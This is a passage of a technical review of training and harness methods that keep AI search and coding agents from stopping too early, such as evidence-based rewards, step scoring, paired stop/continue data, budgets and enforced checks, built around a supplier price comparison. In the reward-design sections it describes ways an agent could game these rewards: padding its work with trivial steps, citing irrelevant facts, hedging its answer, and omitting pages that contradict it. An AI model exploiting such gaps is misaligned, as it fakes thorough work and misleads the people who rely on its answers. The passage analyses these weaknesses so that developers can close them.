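Another approach is to reward the agent for finding evidence. *Beyond Outcome Reward* examines a 3-billion-parameter agent trained only on exact-match rewards. In 23.4% of its runs, the agent skipped searching, repeated a query or issued an invalid one. The paper proposes training in two stages. In the first, a run receives a reward of 1 if the retrieved text contains an accepted answer, and in the second it receives 1 for answering correctly. This reduced faulty runs to 7.0% and increased the share of runs that retrieved the answer from 59.5% to 64.5%.

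The first stage needs only the answer key and a record of what the search tool returned. It works best when the answer is a distinctive name or date that the agent has to find. It works less well for a question like "Which supplier is cheaper?" If the accepted answer is "A", the agent would earn full marks after one query that returned A's own page, because that page contains the name, even though the agent had learned nothing about B.

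Zhang and colleagues set a stricter test, which they call C-GRPO. Before training, a language model breaks each question into simple statements with blanks for the facts the agent has to find. After a run, a judge model and a short program check each statement in three ways:

1. The final response must fill in every blank.
2. The pages it cites must support the completed statement.
3. The statement must connect to the final answer, either directly or through other supported statements.

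The evidence score *E* is the share of statements that pass. The algorithm divides it by the highest score in the group, and the reward is

*R* = 0.7 × *C* + 0.3 × *C* × (*E* / *E*<sub>max</sub>),

where *C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

For the supplier task, the statements might be "the cheaper supplier charges ___" and "the other supplier charges ___". A run that reads only A's price and correctly guesses that A is cheaper passes one of the two. If another run in the group passes both, it scores 1, and the run that guessed scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A run with a wrong answer scores 0, regardless of how many pages it cites.

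With this reward, the number of tool calls fell at first and then rose. On the questions that every version could solve, the larger agent cited an average of 4.3 pages, compared with 3.5 under the plain outcome reward. It met all three requirements for 5.2 of 10.1 statements, compared with 4.0, so about half the statements still lacked adequate support. Averaged over four benchmarks with the longer limit, accuracy was higher than under the plain outcome reward by 6.0 percentage points for the larger agent and 8.0 for the smaller one. At least in these experiments, the agents that gathered more evidence also answered more accurately.

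Zhang and colleagues also found that without the third check, agents learned to cite facts that matched individual statements but were irrelevant to the answer. The small model's score on one benchmark fell from 54.0% to 40.3% when wrong answers could also earn credit for evidence. The judge reads at most 20 cited pages because an agent could otherwise improve its chances by citing every page it had opened.

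Other weaknesses remain. Dividing by the best score in the group gives every lucky run the full reward if no run queries B. The checks don't test whether cited pages are independent, so two copies of one price list could count as much support for a statement as two separate sources. The judge is given only the pages an agent cites, so the agent can leave out a page that contradicts its answer.

A trainer needs an answer key, a judge for every run, and questions that divide neatly into separate facts. Zhang and colleagues compared the judge with human labels and found that it assessed 95% of the statements correctly, but they checked only ten runs. They also say the method may not transfer directly to open-ended questions, where some requirements are unstated.

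### Scoring each step

In *HiPRAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned the two measures from their earlier paper, *Search Wisely*, into a reward. The agent writes its reasoning as separate labelled steps, which a program can count during training. For each search step, the trainer gives the model the query as a standalone question and asks GPT-4.1 mini whether the model's answer matches what the agent concluded after searching. If it does, the search was unnecessary. For each step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks the reasoning and the conclusion, and an error counts as under-search.

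A correct answer in the right format earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.4 multiplied by the share of good steps. For example, a correct answer with three good steps out of four earns 1.3. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2 and no bonus. As in C-GRPO, the bonus requires a correct answer, so the agent can't earn it with steps that look good but don't lead to one.

Wu and colleagues compared training with and without the bonus, using GRPO and an older algorithm called PPO:

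| Model and algorithm | Bonus | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | None | 61.2% | 5.2% | 43.3% |
| | Both errors | 67.2% | 2.3% | 32.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | None | 53.3% | 7.6% | 33.9% |
| | Both errors | 64.5% | 6.2% | 29.0% |
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | None | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| | Both errors | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |
| | Over-search only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
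| | Under-search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |

The paper's main result is that over-search fell to 2.3%, from more than 27% in earlier agents. A fairer comparison is with the same model trained without the bonus, which had a rate of 5.2%. Under-search was harder to remove. With a bonus for avoiding both errors, its rate never fell below 29.0%, and it was 32.6% in the model with the lowest over-search.

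The last two rows are the most useful for a developer worried about early stopping. Rewarding the agent only for avoiding needless searches raised under-search from 47.5% to 52.7% and slightly reduced accuracy. Rewarding it only for avoiding under-search cut under-search to 16.9% and raised over-search by just half a point, though accuracy was 0.8 points lower than with the combined bonus. That may be a good tradeoff if a missed check does much more harm than a wasted query.

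The step checks can miss single-source stopping. Wu and colleagues deliberately don't penalize steps that are correct but incomplete, because judging completeness would require knowing the agent's whole plan, and penalizing such steps tends to make agents search too much. An agent that looks up only A's price and then correctly guesses "A" can therefore earn the same bonus as one that also looks up B's price.

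An agent could also raise its share of good steps by adding trivial ones. One bad step out of two gives a reward of 1.2, but adding eight obviously true statements raises it to 1.36. The answer check accepts any response that contains the correct answer, so an agent could pass it by answering "either A or B" when those are the only options. These possible exploits follow from the formula, and Wu and colleagues don't report seeing them. They found that a larger bonus of 0.6 lowered accuracy, which they attribute to shorter, more cautious plans with fewer steps to correct mistakes.

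The method is demanding to run because the trainer needs an answer key, an agent that follows the step format, and two outside models to check steps throughout training.

### Learning from an agent that already searches

In the full version of their method, Sun and colleagues prevented the search collapse by using a teacher model to train the searchers. They first trained a simpler two-role system, using correct answers and a small bonus for searching, then froze it to serve as the teacher. For each word the searchers wrote, the teacher calculated how likely it would have been to write the same word, and training moved the searcher's probability for that word toward the teacher's.

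This gives feedback on every query, even if the team's final answer is wrong. The resulting team averaged 5.4 searches per run and answered 38.7% of questions correctly, compared with 17.8% for the variant that stopped searching. With an untrained model as the teacher, accuracy was only 29.5%, so the teacher's search skill mattered. But the extra searching doesn't prove that the team learned better when to stop, because its leader also earned a bonus for search activity.

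The teacher model must search well and use a tokenizer compatible with the student's. The student can learn the teacher's faults along with its skills. The bonus in the teacher's own training reached its maximum after two searches, whatever they found, so the teacher could learn to make a second query as a formality and pass that habit on to the student. A developer can check for this by counting the distinct sources in the student's runs.

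### Training on pairs that differ in one decisive fact

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) used labelled examples to directly train a model to decide when to stop. They worked mostly with simulated medical interviews, in which one model asks questions, another plays the patient, and a third makes the diagnosis. After each answer, the researchers had the diagnosing model attempt the case 50 times and recorded how often it was right.

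Liu and colleagues looked for moments when a single answer raised this success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled the conversation up to that point "stop". GPT-4o then replaced the last question, repeatedly if necessary, until the success rate fell below 30%. They labelled this second version, which differs from the first only in the final exchange, "continue". GPT-4o also wrote an explanation for each label, and the trained model learned to give its reasons before deciding.

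A supplier version would use two logs that both contain supplier A's total. One would end with supplier B's total and the other with supplier B's opening hours. Both logs would have the same number of queries and the same two sources, so the model couldn't get the label right by counting queries or sources.

Without training on pairs, a model tends to learn to count turns. Liu and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same number of ordinary examples, and it became more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, regardless of what the patient had said. In the example conversations they examined, the probability that the model trained on pairs would stop rose at the turns where the success rate jumped. On skin-disease cases unlike those in training, the model trained on pairs did better than a rule of stopping after a fixed number of questions, while the untrained model and the comparison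 model did worse.

They also tested whether the models could tell the two halves of a pair apart, using 102 new conversations. In a second test, they trained a simple classifier on the models' hidden states:

| Model | Correct decisions to stop or continue | Classifier accuracy on held-out conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| Trained on pairs, without explanations | 84.9% | 64.5% |
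| Trained on pairs, with explanations | 66.3% | 77.4% |

Training on pairs clearly helped, since guessing would score about 50%. The effect of adding explanations is less clear. They lowered the model's own accuracy by almost 19 percentage points, but Liu and colleagues argue that the version without them had overfitted to familiar examples, and cite the classifier results as support. However, that classifier was tested on only about 31 conversations, and the uncertainty ranges for the two trained models overlap widely (47–79% and 60–89%). The explanations did improve results in the main interview tests.

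The method requires tasks in which one fact makes a large difference and a way to measure success after every step. In mathematics problems, changing a single step rarely had enough effect, so Liu and colleagues had to remove longer stretches of reasoning. They also tested only the decision of when to stop, while a separate model chose the questions. A web agent has to learn both when to stop and what to ask.

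The model imitates fixed labels, so it has no reward to exploit during this training, but it can still learn the wrong cue. In every pair, the decisive fact comes last, so a model could learn to look only at the latest exchange. Adding an irrelevant exchange after the decisive one would test for this. The "stop" label is also lenient, because an answer that raises the success rate from 10% to 60% qualifies even though the diagnosis would still be wrong in 40% of attempts. A trainer would want a much higher threshold for an order that no one can cancel.

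## Preventing early stopping while the agent runs

Someone who can't retrain a model can still change its prompt or its harness. The table shows how five such changes would apply to the question of which supplier is cheaper.

| Option | In the supplier task | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | "Search again if the question asks for a comparison" | The model's decision |
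| Stated budget | "You have eight calls", with a countdown | The model's decision, or the limit |
| List of facts to fill in | Blanks for both suppliers' prices and delivery charges | The model's decision |
| Check before the final answer | The agent compares its answer with the evidence it has read | Usually the model's decision |
| Rule the harness enforces | The software sends the answer back while B's total is missing | The harness |

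Instructions are the easiest method to try, but agents follow them inconsistently. Rules enforced by the harness are more reliable, though a badly designed rule can force a premature answer or a pointless search.

### What developers advise

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends giving the model a "retrieval budget", a written rule for when to stop searching. In the sample rule, the agent makes one broad search for an ordinary question and answers if the results are sufficient. It searches again if a required fact is missing, if the user asked for a comparison or exhaustive coverage, if it has to read a particular document, or if the answer would contain an important unsupported claim. It doesn't search again just to improve the wording or add examples.

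This rule suits the supplier task, because a comparison justifies another search and a question about A's delivery charge usually doesn't. But the model still decides whether a required fact is missing, and the guide reports no tests of how well models follow the rule. The guide also advises developers to keep words like "always" and "never" for invariants and to use looser rules for decisions such as when to search. That advice is sensible for open-ended questions, but the need for evidence about both suppliers is close to an invariant in a two-way price comparison.

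Anthropic has tied effort to the type of question. The 2025 instructions for its research system called for 3–10 tool calls to find a simple fact and, for a comparison, two to four subagents (helper agents) making 10–15 calls each, according to a case study by the software company ZenML. Dividing the work may help if each subagent researches a different supplier, but setting the number of calls doesn't determine which sources the agents read.

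Developers also have to revise such advice as models change. OpenAI warned that GPT-5 gathered context thoroughly by default and suggested a tool budget. For GPT-5.4, it suggested telling the model not to stop early when another call would probably improve the result, according to AI Productivity's *OpenAI Publishes Official Prompt Guidance for GPT-5.4*. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced its general prompting page with a guide for each model, according to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026), and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* links to separate advice for GPT-6 Astra. An instruction that stopped one model from searching too much could make its successor stop too early, so developers should retest their instructions after every upgrade.

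OpenAI also recommends setting GPT-5.5's reasoning effort higher for more complex tasks. But more reasoning doesn't guarantee more searching, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the 88-page shopping tasks showed.

### Agents that recognize useless results and keep searching

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that stop too late, but its experiments are relevant here because they compare prompts, budgets and an enforced rule on the same questions.

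Each agent answered HotpotQA questions from a collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. It could take up to eight actions, including its final answer. To simulate a failing source, Zhang and colleagues replaced search results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. They tested six conditions, in which the source worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or started to fail at the third result. The average success rates given here cover all six.

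To find out how an agent judged each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the last result was useful. The original conversation didn't include the question, so it couldn't affect the run. Every model whose judgments they recorded called 97–100% of the failing source's results useless. Four of the five models checked on necessary paragraphs called 77–98% of them useful when they first retrieved them, and Qwen2.5-7B called only 57% useful, so the models weren't simply rejecting everything.

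Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions and nearly always kept searching until the budget ran out. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one without being forced to. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

The agents might have kept searching because they expected the source to recover, but their own estimates don't fully explain why they continued. Llama-3.1-8B rated answering immediately as the better choice at 595 points in its runs, but it answered immediately at only 32 of them.

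### Comparing decisions at the same step

Checking whether an agent answers more often after a long run of useless results isn't enough to show what makes it stop, because the number of useless results can rise with the number of steps. If the source fails from the start, an agent that always answers at step six would appear to be responding to the five useless results before it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare decisions at the same step. Their time-matched contrast is

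Δ = *P*(answer | every result so far was useless) − *P*(answer | the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful).

"Useless" and "useful" are the agent's own judgments. The calculation pools decisions made after three to six results and excludes the final action, when the agent must answer or fail.

After reading four results, an agent might answer 30% of the time when all four were useless, and 10% of the time when the second was useful and the last two weren't. Its Δ would then be +0.20. An agent that stops at a fixed step answers equally often in both cases, so its Δ is zero. A negative Δ means the agent answers more often when it has found something useful earlier.

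Zhang and colleagues measured Δ for four open models under seven conditions:

| What changed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission, plus a stated budget and countdown | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission, plus the five-result rule in words | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
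| Budget, plus a price for each call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| A running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not run |
| Five-result rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

A negative value isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent that has found useful evidence may be right to answer. In a further analysis that allowed for this, each additional useless result lowered the three smaller models' chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points when they had no help, and raised it by 15 to 17 points under the enforced rule.

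### Why the prompts fell short

The prompts did affect how soon agents stopped. Qwen3-8B often answered far too soon when it was allowed to answer from memory. When the source recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before it had seen any real results.

The stated budget led the three smaller models to wait for the deadline. On a source that never recovered, 51–79% of their answers came on the last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget, the typical answer came on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. The agents made about twice as many calls to that source and got no more questions right.

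Putting the five-result rule in the prompt worked partly for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, and not for the other models. Giving the small models a running count of useless results also didn't help them use the evidence to decide when to stop, so losing count wasn't their only problem.

With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions when the source failed permanently, up from 11% with it off. But when the source recovered after two failures, the reasoning model answered 47% of questions before seeing a real result. Reasoning replaced some late stops with early ones, as did permission to answer from memory.

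Success rates alone would not have shown most of this. Qwen3-8B averaged 46.4% with the stated budget and 47.4% with the enforced rule, even though it mostly waited for the deadline when given the budget.

### What the enforced rule achieved

Under the enforced rule, the harness required a judgment after each result. After five useless results in a row, it removed the search tools, so the agent could only answer. This guarantees a positive Δ, so the increase in correct answers is more informative. Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, which improved most, from 50.1% to 59.8%. The agents also stopped at the same point when the budget doubled.

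Part of the gain came from stopping at the right time. A control rule that made random judgments, with the same overall share of "useless" judgments, scored 1.1 to 2.9 points lower in the three smaller models. On 300 new questions, the gain was 3.0 to 6.1 points across the four open models.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without aid, decided when to stop partly based on the evidence. The rule raised its success rate from 40% to 51% when a source failed permanently, but the model's average gain of 2.2 points could be due to chance.

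The rule can also cause early stopping. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at five for sources that recovered after at most three failures. When they tested a source that recovered after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41.0% to 19.7% because the harness forced an answer just before the source started working.

### What this implies for stopping too early

These results don't show that an enforced rule prevents single-source stopping, because the five-result rule can only end a search, not prolong it. On the permanently failing source, Qwen2.5-7B typically answered at its second action, with or without the rule.

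The stated budget did help with early stopping in that model. After one or two failed results, Qwen2.5-7B answered 34% of the time with no help, 32% with permission to answer from memory, and 4% with the budget and countdown. When the source recovered after one failure, the model's success rate rose from 16.0% to 40.7%. A developer whose agent gives up quickly could therefore try telling it how many calls remain. In the supplier task, though, the agent could still spend all those calls on A.

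Zhang and colleagues show that an agent can judge its evidence correctly but not act on that judgment, which could also lead it to answer early. In Bronder's experiment, for example, Qwen3-32B noted that a missing value could change the answer but sometimes answered without looking it up. Other agents may stop early because they don't notice that anything is missing. A reminder of the missing fact should help these agents more than those that already know it is missing.

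An evaluator could adapt the time-matched contrast to measure how much an agent's stopping depends on the evidence. For example, the evaluator could compare how often the agent answers after two calls when it has B's total and when it doesn't. If it answers 90% of the time with the total and 10% without it, its stopping depends on the evidence. If it answers 70% of the time either way, it is probably stopping out of habit.

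In another experiment, closer to the supplier problem, Zhang and colleagues gave agents a backup search tool that always worked and told them to use it when the main one didn't help. When the main tool failed throughout, Llama-3.1-8B had switched by the fourth action on only 17% of questions. Disabling the main tool after five useless results raised the model's success rate from 5.0% to 22.3%. An agent that keeps retrying supplier A's broken price page may likewise run out of calls before it reaches B. A rule against over-search should therefore block the failing source and keep the others available.

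Giving agents an easier way to stop has a similar tradeoff in coding. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents repair tasks they couldn't finish without outside help. A tool for handing the task to a person cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. But agents with the tool also handed off a few tasks prematurely, when the fault would have cleared by itself.

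### Holding an action until the evidence is in

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, built a rule that prolongs the investigation. Their software, ECLoop, sits between a coding agent and the code it is repairing. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the bug report and an outline of the code, and lists what the agent should examine before it edits or submits anything.
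2. A program links each item to specific code. For example, "inspect the callers" becomes a list of the functions that call the one the agent wants to edit. It drops any item it can't link.
3. As the agent works, the program ticks off items using the log of files opened and commands run. It ignores the agent's own claims to have checked something. The agent sees what remains.
4. If the agent proposes an edit or submission while a relevant item is missing, the program holds it and names the item. After three holds on the same target, it lets the action through and records what was missing.

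Searching and reading are never restricted. Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software repairs, with two models and two harnesses:

| Harness and model | Repaired without ECLoop | Repaired with ECLoop | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | −12.1% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | −6.2% |
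| Codex, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | −5.4% |
| Codex, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | −1.4% |

Token use fell, even counting the call that writes the list, probably because agents spent less time pursuing bad edits. ECLoop spoiled a few repairs, mostly when agents kept proposing the same unsupported action until it reached the hold limit and went through.

In a smaller test on 100 bugs, GPT-5-mini repaired 68 with the full system. It repaired 63 when the agent couldn't see the list of missing items, 58 when the program didn't hold actions, and 58 when a prose summary replaced the structured list. The list and the hold both seem to matter, though differences of this size on 100 bugs are imprecise.

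Xu and colleagues also had the models review and revise their finished patches up to three times. This slightly lowered the repair rate, to 54.8% for GPT-5-mini and 74.0% for MiniMax-M2.5. They conclude that reviewing a finished patch can't make up for decisions based on too little evidence. Their results don't support a claim that broad, because the models weren't required to gather missing evidence during the review. A late check can work if it sends the agent back for a particular fact, as Bronder's automatic checker did.

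ECLoop can confirm that an agent opened a file but not that it understood the contents. The same model writes the list and does the repair, so it may overlook the same thing twice. Xu and colleagues didn't test the equivalent for agents that answer questions, which would be to hold back the final answer.

### Checking a purchase before making it

Li and colleagues added two parts to the harness in their shopping benchmark, CAVEAT, and called the result CAVEAT-Harness. Before the agent starts browsing, the model turns the request into a fixed list of requirements, preferences and any priorities the user stated. The agent can also call a verification tool before it buys. The tool requires an account of every option and evidence that the search covered them all, such as a quotation of the total number of results. It withholds approval if any facts are unknown or conflicting. Because the agent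 can skip the tool, this check is weaker than one the harness enforces.

On the 88-page tasks with all eight steering practices on, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort bought the best product in 0% of runs with the ordinary harness and 80% with CAVEAT-Harness. It did so in 13.3% of runs with only similar advice in the prompt, 6.7% with only the fixed list, and 66.7% with only the verification tool, so most of the gain came from verification. Agents sometimes searched more widely because they knew the tool was there. Each condition had only 15 runs, three on each of five tasks, so 80% means 12 runs.

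On the 20 ordinary retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra at low effort improved from 11.7% to 30.0% with the prompt and to 66.7% with CAVEAT-Harness. Longer runs explain only part of this gain, since runs took 2.2 times as long with the prompt and 2.6 times as long with CAVEAT-Harness as they did with the ordinary harness.

The harness did little for a weaker model. On 16 retail tasks, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 0% to 4.2%, or two of 48 runs. These tasks are smaller than the 88-page ones, so the result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 80%, but it shows that a model may be unable to follow a procedure even when the harness supplies it.

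Li and colleagues then trained the smaller model to follow the procedure. It first imitated successful GPT-5.6 Sol runs in a separate artificial shop. Next, it attempted four laptop tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed what it would have done at each step, including after the smaller model's mistakes. The trained model, CAVEAT-27B, bought the best product in 22.9% of runs on the same 16 tasks, none of which involved laptops. Someone who can't train a model would probably do better to switch to a stronger one than to write a more elaborate check.

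### A check for the supplier task

These experiments favour a short list of required facts combined with a harness that can hold the answer. For the supplier question, the agent would complete this record before answering:

1. **Question:** which supplier has the lower total for this order, including delivery?
2. **Supplier A:** the price of the goods, the delivery charge, and the tool result containing each figure.
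3. **Supplier B:** the same three entries.
4. **Blanks:** could any possible value of a missing figure change the answer?
5. **Next step:** answer if no blank could change the result. Otherwise, query a source that could fill the blank. If there isn't one, tell the manager which figure is missing.

A program would confirm that each figure appears in the cited result and that the result came from the right supplier. It would also add up the totals. If a decisive figure were missing, it would return the answer to the agent and identify the missing figure. After three attempts it would release the answer marked "unconfirmed", so that a faulty check couldn't keep the agent in a loop.

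Suppose the agent tries to answer "A" after reading only A's $500 total. Both of B's entries are blank, so the program holds back the answer. Once the agent finds that B charges $510 for the goods alone, the program releases the answer without waiting for B's delivery charge.

### How the check fails

The check has to require particular facts about B, and the program has to find those facts in B's results. A simpler check might require only two tool calls or two web addresses before an answer, but an agent can meet either requirement without reading anything about B, as happened in the supplier log.

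Copied information is harder to catch. Suppose B's own system is down, and the check accepts a delivery charge if two websites agree on it. If both sites copied the figure from the same trade newsletter, the check passes even though the agent has only one independent source. It is safer to ask for the original document and to count all sites whose figures are of unknown origin as one source. Agents may not find the original without prompting. In his 2025 blog post *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's finding that early agents in its research system preferred content farms to authoritative sources.

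The same check wastes calls on simple lookups. If the manager asks only for A's delivery charge, one call is enough, but a fixed form would still require B's price, B's delivery charge and a second source for A's figure, adding at least three needless calls. The list therefore has to depend on the question.

If a model writes the list for each question, it may leave out B's total, and the program will then approve an answer based only on A. For questions that come up often, a person can write the list once and reuse it. For the rest, an evaluator can review a sample of the model's lists before relying on them.

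The figures can be wrong even when the list is complete. B's page may show last year's price, or the tool may return only part of the order, a problem the partial-data monitor described earlier often failed to detect.

### Measuring the added cost

Running the same questions with and without a check, several times each, shows how much overhead the check adds. The questions should include simple lookups as well as comparisons, since comparisons alone would hide the needless searches the check causes. The record for each run should include the tool calls, tokens, time and money used, and whether the answer was correct and properly supported.

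An evaluation of a stopping check should count the calls the check itself makes. Zhang and colleagues scored each condition by subtracting 0.05 from its success rate for every tool call. With Qwen3-8B, the enforced rule averaged 47.4% success and 4.09 tool calls, for a score of 0.474 − 0.05 × 4.09 = 0.27, compared with 0.21 for the unaided agent. But the rule also made 4.01 judgment calls per question, and subtracting 0.05 for each of those lowers its score to 0.07. That penalty is too large for a one-word reply, which normally takes fewer resources than a search, but it shows how much the result depends on which calls are counted. Zhang and colleagues avoided most of the judgment calls by having a simple program look for the judgment in the agent's written reasoning, which brought the score back up to about 0.27.

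Cost per correct result is often more useful than cost per run. Using mini-swe-agent with GPT-5-mini, Xu and colleagues spent $23.60 to repair 281 bugs without ECLoop (8.4 cents each) and $21.18 to repair 340 with it (6.2 cents each).

A check on ordinary questions may instead raise costs. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 questions, of which 200 are comparisons and 800 are lookups. Each check costs 0.2 cents and each tool call costs 1 cent. The check leads to 60 useful calls on comparisons and 80 needless ones on lookups. It corrects 22 wrong answers but causes two new errors, both on comparisons. The checks cost $2.00 and the extra calls cost $1.40, so each of the 20 net corrections costs 17 cents.

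Checking the lookups accounts for $2.40 of that $3.40 and yields no corrections. Running the check only on comparisons would reduce the cost to 5 cents per correction, provided the harness can recognize a comparison. If it mistakes one for a lookup, it skips the check, and the agent can again answer after reading only A's price.
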